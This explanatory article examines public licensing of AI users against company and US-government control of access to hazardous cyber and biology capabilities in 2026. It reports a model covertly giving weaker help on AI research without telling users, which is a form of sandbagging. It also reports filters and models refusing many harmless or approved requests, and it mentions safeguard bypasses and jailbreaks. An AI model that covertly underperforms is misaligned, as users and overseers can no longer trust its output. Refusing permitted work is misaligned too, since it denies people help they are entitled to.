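# Public licensing of AI users as an alternative to company decisions about access

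## Who decides access to hazardous AI capability, and what a user licence would change

Public licensing of AI users is a proposal for a government body, rather than an AI company, to decide who may use the most dangerous abilities of AI models. Governments already license people to handle controlled drugs, explosives and some pathogens. With AI, the decision has rested mainly with the *provider*, the company that offers a model and controls access to it. That began to change in the United States in 2026. The Next Web reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that companies would now need government approval for their lists of *trusted partners*, the organisations that get early or restricted access to their strongest models, though officials called participation voluntary.

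*Hazardous capabilities* are AI abilities, such as advanced virology or finding flaws in software, that have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause mass harm. Through a *user licence*, a public authority would permit a named person or organisation to use such a capability. The value of licensing depends on whether it can treat similar users alike while keeping dangerous users out.

### How a provider controls access

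The strongest models mostly run on computers that the provider owns or rents. Users send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse it, slow the customer down or close the account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind layers such controls. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, then use classifiers, programs that score the probability of harm, to detect what the training missed. The provider can also reserve a dangerous model for vetted users and approved purposes. Deleting the dangerous knowledge would be simpler, but Shah and colleagues judged that the technique remained elusive and might also damage useful abilities. None of these controls holds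 for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's permission.

Vetting users matters because the same capability can serve both attack and defence. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The company sorts cybersecurity requests to the model into four categories, ranging from ransomware to routine work such as secure coding. The difficult requests fall in between, in a category Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, which includes breaking into a system to test it and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). A tester hired by a bank and a thief who means to rob it need the same help. Anthropic writes that they differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A filter works only from the text of the request, and the thief can type whatever the tester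 would. Anthropic therefore chose to block this category until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

These filters can make two kinds of mistake: a *wrongful refusal*, which turns away a legitimate user, and a *wrongful approval*, which lets in a dangerous one. Tightening a filter reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Anthropic deliberately did this with Fable 5, adding a wide "safety margin" of harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. It did the same in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched with a very broad filter because waiting for a finer one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, then spent several weeks narrowing it to allow benign uses. Providers can reduce both errors at once if they reliably know who is asking, so some run a *trusted access programme*,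 their own scheme for giving vetted users what they withhold from the public. The best-known are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Free refusal and the duty to serve

These programmes run on *provider discretion*, meaning that each provider chooses whom to serve, using criteria that it sets and can change. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) documents how these criteria differ between developers, both in the content they prohibit and in the kinds of use they restrict. A refused customer has few alternatives. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 88% of spending on API access to models.

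The worry is that a company free to refuse anyone in the name of safety can refuse a rival, a critic or an outsider on the same grounds. Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on a Claude model. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later Anthropic, which sells a coding tool of its own, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to a set of Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

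Safety did come into a second dispute, over Fable 5 itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Within about a day, the company apologised and made the limits visible, but it kept them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company's two reasons for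 keeping them: its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up with the United States.

Neither episode proves that a provider has used safety as a pretext. Anthropic never claimed that Windsurf was dangerous, and the national-security reason for the Fable limits may well be sincere. But the Fable case shows that one filter can serve both a commercial and a security purpose, and that an outsider cannot tell how much each purpose influenced the decision to use it.

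The traditional remedy is a *duty to serve*, a legal obligation on a supplier to deal with every qualified customer on fair terms. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that lawmakers required nondiscriminatory access from railroads, then from telegraph and telephone companies, and they want the same for AI. No serious proposal counts every paying customer as qualified, which would forbid safety refusals altogether and give the thief as good a claim to access as the bank's tester. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) would impose neutrality duties only where observable evidence shows that a provider acts as a gatekeeper. Ramzanali and Rajan would exempt refusals that address unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, or misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

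But someone has to apply those exemptions. If the provider does, it regains its discretion over access. Anthropic's second reason for the Fable limits, for example, would fit the exemption for adversarial nations. A regulator or court could review the provider's judgement afterwards, but by then a start-up may have lost its customers, and Ramzanali and Rajan themselves complain that antitrust litigation is slow and expensive.

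American rail law avoids this problem by having the government settle the safety question first. According to Union Pacific's *Safety Practices, Equipment and Regulations*, a railroad must carry hazardous material that a customer hands over in line with federal transport rules, while trucking and barge companies may refuse. The federal appeals court in Washington has said more generally that the duty to carry holds where the responsible agencies have issued comprehensive safety regulations. Railroads have sometimes been reluctant to accept this duty. In 2009, according to the Surface Transportation Board (2009), Union Pacific declined to quote rates for new chlorine shipments that would travel an average of 1,900 miles and pass through two urban areas the government rated as high-threat, and it asked the Board how far its obligation went.

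A user licence would divide the work in the same way, with the public body judging whether an applicant is safe and the provider serving whoever holds a licence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI licensing authority would have to judge a person's intentions, while an inspector can physically examine a tank car.

### Seven tasks inside one decision

Deciding who gets access involves seven tasks, which different bodies can do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its scheme for security professionals, shows how those tasks are divided when a provider is in charge.

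| Task | What it involves | Who does it in Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the hazard | Choosing which abilities need permission | Anthropic |
| Setting criteria | Choosing what an applicant must show | Anthropic |
| Checking applicants | Finding out whether the applicant's claims are true | Anthropic, relying on government identity documents, business registration and industry certificates |
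| Deciding | Granting or refusing | Anthropic, which reviews top-tier applications with the US government |
| Serving | Supplying the capability | Anthropic, directly or through cloud companies |
| Monitoring | Looking for misuse | Anthropic, using data it requires users to let it keep |
| Revoking | Narrowing or ending access | Anthropic, "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies |

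Governments have a role even in this programme. They maintain the passports and company registers it depends on, and a government takes part in the review for the top tier. A licensing law could make the public role much larger and still leave some decisions to the provider. Officials might set the criteria and decide on applicants, but the provider would keep a veto if it could still turn licensees away. Or the law might require the provider to serve everyone who qualifies but leave the checking to the provider, which would then still control who counts as qualified.

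Monitoring is the hardest task to transfer from companies to a public authority, because users' requests arrive on the provider's machines. The authority would learn of most misuse from the provider's reports. A provider with a grudge against a licensed rival could therefore still harm it by reporting it, unless someone independent examines the evidence before the authority revokes the licence.

If one body decides who gets access and another supplies it, the supplier also needs a way to verify the decision. A *portable credential*, a digitally signed proof of licence that any provider can check, would allow this. The companies' programmes currently share no such credential. Within Anthropic's programme, an approval for one of a customer's accounts does not even carry over to another account that Anthropic treats as a separate organisation.

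### What kind of licence

Most earlier discussion of licensing AI concerned the *developer licence*, which is permission to build or release a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how this might work, with separate licences for the data centre, for training the model and for deploying it, each carrying conditions on security and testing. A government could run this whole system without deciding which customers get access to the finished model's riskiest functions. Europe requires both kinds of permission for cars. A manufacturer needs official approval before selling a new car model, and the buyer needs a driving licence to drive it.

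The driving licence is also a *mandatory-issue licence*, one that the authority must grant to any applicant who meets listed criteria. A candidate who is old enough, can see well enough and passes the tests gets the licence, whatever the examiner thinks of him. American gun law calls this "shall issue". It uses "may issue" for a *discretionary licence*, which the authority can refuse even to an applicant who meets the listed criteria. Bars often need a discretionary licence, and in many places a licensing board can turn down a qualified applicant because the street already has enough bars.

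The choice between them matters because handing a decision to government does not by itself make it neutral. *Nondiscrimination* here means treating applicants alike unless they differ in a way relevant to safety, and officials can fail at that just as companies can. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a national-security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports the court's finding that the aim was to punish the company for refusing a contract. Anthropic is a provider, but an official with discretion over user licences could treat an awkward user the same way. A mandatory-issue licence removes that discretion, but it also prevents officials from refusing someone who passes every listed test and still seems suspicious, and a patient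 attacker can prepare for published tests.

### Six questions for every scheme

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the companies' access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. These are among six questions that apply equally to a company programme, a government approval and a licence for dynamite.

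1. Does whoever decides publish the criteria? An applicant cannot contest a test that nobody will show him, and neither can anyone else see whether two similar applicants got the same treatment.

2. Must the authority grant permission when an applicant meets the criteria, and by when? Publication alone settles little. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each type of applicant and adds that "Matching a row doesn't guarantee approval." A deadline matters because an authority that may not refuse can often still delay.

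3. Does a refusal come with reasons and an independent review? Without reasons the applicant has nothing to answer, and a second look by the same official may only repeat the first.

4. Must the supplier then serve? OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to its cyber programme, and a licence with no duty behind it might be worth no more. Scarcity complicates the duty. When Anthropic planned in spring 2026 to extend its Mythos model from roughly 50 organisations to 120, The Next Web reports, the White House objected partly that the company lacked the computing power to serve them without degrading the government's own access. If capacity runs short, a duty to serve needs a rule for sharing it out.

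5. What danger does the scheme stop, and what does it miss? Careful vetting of customers is no help against people who get in some other way: on the day Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a small group from a private online forum gained access without authorisation. Nor does it help if the law draws the hazard too narrowly. RUSI recalls that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets with a commercially available model and its own custom software. Open-weight models lie outside any scheme that depends on a provider checking a licence.

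6. What does it cost legitimate users? The bill includes fees, paperwork and waiting, and also privacy, where monitoring requires a user to let the provider keep records of sensitive work. It weighs unevenly. Anthropic admits individuals only to the lowest of its three tiers, and asks a small testing firm without recognised credentials for a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. A large bank can assign staff to requirements like these, while a capable researcher working alone may have no way to meet them at all.

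## How AI companies vet users for restricted cyber and biology models

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company's safeguards had hindered honest security work, so it offered to relax them for users who verified their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move from restricting what models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The programme, now called Daybreak, has applications, identity checks, conditions and grades of permission like a licensing office, but OpenAI sets all the rules itself.

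### Applying to OpenAI

Before OpenAI checks an individual's identity, it requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, and it disables password sign-in on the account. The applicant, who must be at least 18, then goes through an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this involves a government ID and a "know your customer" check, the kind banks run on new clients. The key protects against theft of an approved user's login, which an identity check cannot do. Completing every step does not guarantee approval. An approved user who later turns off the extra security can lose access, and then has to repeat the identity check and apply again.

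An administrator submits a single application on behalf of an organisation. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans. According to OpenAI, the access it grants depends on identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion has little to do with danger, since a large security vendor can show more of this ability than an equally safe two-person consultancy.

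An approved organisation also accepts a contract. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian request page from August 2026, gives the terms in English. The person applying attests that the answers are accurate and that he or she has authority to sign. A false answer breaches the contract, and the customer must report any material change in the answers. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and the customer must report suspected misuse to OpenAI at once. Government users and contractors supporting them get a separate, narrower tier, which they may use for an approved government mission but not for general corporate security.

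Under the same contract, OpenAI may suspend or terminate access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services "or its business". Such clauses are common and not necessarily sinister, but this one lets OpenAI cut off access for reasons other than safety. The terms would give little protection to a start-up in the position of Windsurf, which lost its Claude models while a rival of Anthropic was trying to buy it.

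### What approval buys

Daybreak has two main tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to models that OpenAI trains specially for this work. The strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires its own additional approval.

Blue and Red differ because OpenAI uses two safeguards, a filter outside the model that screens requests and training that makes the model itself decline some of them. Blue removes only the filter. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, including bypassing logins and chaining exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which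 comes with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue approval therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI designed the test and chose the requests, so the figures do not show how much everyday defensive work Blue unblocks.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. When OpenAI introduced the two tiers in August, it described both as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, it was offering Red only to businesses and enterprises, although it acknowledged that some individuals might have it as an exception. The restriction now matters more because OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, relax their standard safeguards only for Red users. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still face the standard safeguards on these models.

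OpenAI continues to check approved users for suspicious activity with automated monitors. This requires seeing their requests, which conflicts with some customers' wish to have no records kept. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on use without record-keeping, particularly when a customer reaches the model through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who is using it.

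Applicants who fail verification have few ways to contest the result. OpenAI may let them try again, but its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Some people never get a decision because Daybreak is not available in every region. After correcting a technical fault in its own verification process, OpenAI also removed an unstated number of individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told the people affected to apply again under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access.

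### Anthropic's chosen partners and its later applicants

Anthropic began by choosing which organisations could use its model Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave them access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nine of the eleven outside launch partners were technology or security companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free software. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access at launch.

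In June, Anthropic added about 150 partners to Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity AI program. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that this brought the total to roughly 200, and that new members had to meet security criteria set by Anthropic. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, the new members came from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic did not identify the organisations or the countries.

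Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's partners as organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible basis for rationing a scarce and dangerous tool, but it does little to show that the selection was fair. A company with equally important software could not use it to establish a claim to join, and nobody outside could compare the organisations Anthropic accepted with those it passed over.

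Membership also had commercial value. Three of the launch partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and they got the model before competitors outside the project. In ProMarket's *Project Glasswing*, Madhavi Singh warns that the consortium could violate antitrust law and argues for regulatory oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. Her warning is about a risk and is not proof that the partners have colluded.

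In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. It moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier, Specialized Access, without requiring new approval for current models. New applicants to that tier go through the joint review with the US government. The table compares the two companies' tiers as of the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
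|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity check and security key for individuals; details of the organisation and its work for others | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Stronger verification than Blue | None published |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
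| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Stricter security controls and proof of a record in testing | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier does not allow | None |

Anthropic is the more specific of the two about evidence. An established testing firm can support a Red Team application with one item from a list, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw. A company's in-house team needs more evidence, starting with proof that the company runs a security programme. A recognised certificate or a year-old bug bounty scheme is enough to show this. The team must also name its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certifications,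 published research or a redacted test report. While applicants to the higher tiers wait, Anthropic gives them access to any lower tier they qualify for. Those it turns down can reapply after seven days.

Some of Anthropic's other considerations are much harder for an applicant to check. In October the company listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among the users it has approved. Each policy is defensible, but together they treat like applicants unequally. For example, a contractor that works mostly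 for police forces might get access more easily from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites institutions to apply to use its general models for legitimate life-science work. An applicant must prove its identity, show that the person applying has authority to act for it, and have a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI also asks the institution to attest to its internal controls, including a way for staff to report misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions address the risk that a trusted employee will misuse the models, which checking the institution's identity would not reveal. The page sets no deadline for OpenAI's decision and contains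 the same "sole discretion" clause as the cyber contract.

OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application process. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with a Business or Enterprise agreement can request access, and laboratories at US universities can use an academic plan. University laboratories in other countries would apparently need a commercial agreement. OpenAI's *Request access* calls this a limited release and says that organisations not admitted now may be eligible later. So OpenAI may turn down an applicant only because it has no room yet, without having found the applicant unsafe.

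In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that the Claude Fable models would continue to block professional work in biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the company's less capable Opus models. The company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to its strongest class of model, and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of its cybersecurity programme, so approval under that programme does not lift the restrictions on biology work.

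### Who gets in, and who is refused

By September 2026 OpenAI had admitted thousands of defenders in 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is ten times as many organisations as in Glasswing, though the comparison is rough because many of the 2,000 may have only the Blue tier. The figures cover only those OpenAI accepted, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of wrongful refusal. The better evidence on wrongful refusal concerns blocked requests.

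Anthropic's biology filter on Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that at launch the company blocked almost all biology questions and accepted that this would cause many false alarms. Blocked questions went to an older and weaker model, so users usually still got an answer. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes Fable refusing to discuss mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and are a standard topic in school biology. In August Anthropic revised the filter to exempt uses it considered benign, which cut these diversions by about 85%. The size of the cut suggests that most of the blocked questions had been harmless. Professional biologists gained much less from the change than students and patients did, because the company deliberately kept blocking their work.

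Security researchers have had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval did not always solve this. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI reserved for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's August test, and OpenAI acknowledged researchers' complaints about the model's persistent refusals. Approved users can therefore still be denied the capability their approval is supposed to cover. A public licence would have the same weakness if it required the provider to accept a customer but not to adjust the model for them.

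The first organisations to get access were mostly large and American. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April, all American companies. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. No foreign bank appeared on that list or among Glasswing's named launch partners, although foreign banks face the same attackers. OpenAI gave its cyber model to one foreign public body, the UK's AI Security Institute, for testing.

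The companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, community banks and maintainers of free software, starting in the United States. Money solves only part of the problem for smaller defenders, because they may also need several approvals. For example, a small consultancy that wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs Anthropic to approve it for its own internal work and then to approve each service it sells.

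Under an agreement that began in October, OpenAI promised to approve every verified US federal, state, local or tribal government entity for Daybreak Blue. It tells other applicants that approval is not automatic. For government entities, Blue works like a mandatory-issue licence, since proof of status is enough. The promise shows that a provider can commit in advance to a simple public criterion, at least for its lower tier and for customers it already regards as safe.

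Vetting can also fail by admitting people who misuse the models. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks will probably not prevent all misuse and presents them as one safeguard among several. Outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview even though it was restricted to about 50 organisations. Some harm may also occur without a dangerous user, because OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment, meaning that the model itself may act in ways nobody intended. It advises customers to run these models in closed environments away from important systems.

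### The case for leaving the decision with providers

The companies' strongest argument for deciding access themselves is speed. OpenAI expanded a pilot into a programme with several tiers in six months, while revising its security requirements and the list of models in each tier. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three in October. It was not then reviewing applications from firms that wanted to build security products on its models, but by early December it had begun to accept some. An agency that had to consult the public before each rule change could not have kept up, and meanwhile it might have left defenders with the imprecise filters they were complaining about.

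Providers also know more about the danger. They test each model before release and can decide that an approval sufficient for one model is too weak for the next, as OpenAI did when it kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 for Blue users. They also see how customers behave after approval. OpenAI argues that risk depends on the model, the user, the evidence for trusting that user and the level of access, and that providers need to see how their models are used to judge it.

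OpenAI's contract puts much of the legal risk on the user, who has no say in the rules. A cyber customer who breaks the terms must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. OpenAI still bears the damage to its reputation and the cost of any claim the customer cannot pay. Companies can argue that they should choose whom to trust because they will take the blame if something goes wrong, but these terms weaken that argument.

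OpenAI also does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", an objection that would apply to a government licence as much as to a company list. It wants "clear, objective criteria" and more automated checks, as a fair licensing system should have. Daybreak fits that description less well, because an applicant's value to the wider security community counts towards the decision and people who fail verification cannot find out why. OpenAI does decide centrally who can use its own models, and the many customers who want those models in particular cannot apply anywhere else.

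Critics reply that nothing outside the companies holds them to their stated principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on common criteria, and neither provides for an independent body to hear appeals. OpenAI can also change its biology terms by posting a new version on its website, so a customer who met every condition last month may fail this month without having done anything different.

The arguments from speed and knowledge are persuasive for some parts of the job but weak for others. A provider is well placed to identify a new model's dangerous abilities and to notice when a customer starts misusing them. It has no comparable advantage in verifying an applicant's identity or his firm's record in security testing, because a public official could read the documents that Anthropic relies on for that just as well.

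## The US government's approval of AI customers in 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration began to share in companies' decisions about who could use the strongest AI models, although no licensing law gave it that role. It did so through an executive order, a letter to one company, private requests and a framework that it declined to publish.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

The process began in April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered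 frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a new model is covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and work with the government to choose those partners. A bank chosen as a partner could search its own software for flaws before the model's general release gave criminals the same tool, but other banks would have to wait for that release.

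The order gives little guidance on who should be a partner. Early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another section directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. An applicant could not use these purposes to show that it qualifies.

Two further clauses limit the order's legal effect. Under Section 3(c), the framework does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, releasing or distributing new models. This mainly rules out a licence for developers. The clause does not mention permission for users, though a rule about who may receive a model would arguably restrict its distribution. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company left off the list could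 not sue under the order.

On the day the order was signed, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government could not veto launches and that developers still controlled their timing. It expected agencies to define a covered model through rulemaking and consultation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that vague criteria and a government role in choosing partners give "the executive a great deal of discretion", as quoted in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. WilmerHale described the order's text accurately, but Londoño better anticipated what happened in the following weeks.

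### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its more capable relative, Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

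The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, usually works from published lists. These sort goods and technologies into numbered categories, and exporters use them to check whether a product needs a licence for a given destination. BIS can also bypass the lists with an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS uses such a letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to write a general rule first, and the letter does not restrict competitors selling similar products. The public could read Anthropic's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

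The letter did not formally restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate American users from foreign ones in time. The export rules count people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations as foreign if they are incorporated abroad. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so a provider cannot use it to tell a Canadian engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. Business customers are even harder to check, since a single account may carry requests from thousands of employees.

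A portable credential that recorded each user's legal status would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would also have made people prove their nationality to use a chatbot. Nationality has some bearing on the risk of espionage. It is still a poor measure of the danger each user poses, since a rule based on it would admit an American thief and exclude a Canadian who defends an American bank.

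### The case for acting fast

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the government to act, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If the report was right, officials had good reason to hurry, because attackers can use a broken safeguard the day they learn of it, while a public rule takes months to write. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown was sceptical of the government's legal reasoning but thought the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and severe critic of the administration, conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

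Anthropic responded that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.

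The company distinguished this narrow bypass from a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of a model's forbidden abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic doubted that any provider could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that a general standard of recalling models over such bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But outsiders can test the comparison with GPT-5.5. If the comparison holds, the letter removed one model but left another on the market that an attacker could use just as well for the same task.

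Anthropic wanted a statute that would let officials block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreigner, regardless of country or use.

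The harder problem was whether Anthropic exported anything when it answered a foreigner's question. Export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. The rule would apply to a Canadian using Fable in Chicago only if the model counted as controlled technology and letting someone type questions to it counted as releasing that technology.

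The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the second step is a considerable stretch. A user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the model's parameters, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to release it. Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

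Commerce's most promising reply concerns *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models, so it can hardly deny that access may pass on some of what a model can do. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable program that customers receive as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

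Under another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Controlling answers would come closer to the actual danger, since an attacker wants the exploit and doesn't need the model that wrote it. But Commerce's letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. The government's position is strongest for foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the model's parameters, because those parameters are the technology itself.

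Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The argument matters for models other than Fable because, if answering a prompt is an export, the government can already require permission for foreign users of any American model, one provider at a time and by confidential letter. If answering a prompt is not an export, officials need Congress to pass a new law to control such access, and that law could include criteria and appeals.

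### Approved customers

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to Protect Democracy, government agencies designated these partners, and neither their names nor the selection criteria became public. Fable, the less powerful version with safeguards designed for the general public, remained unavailable.

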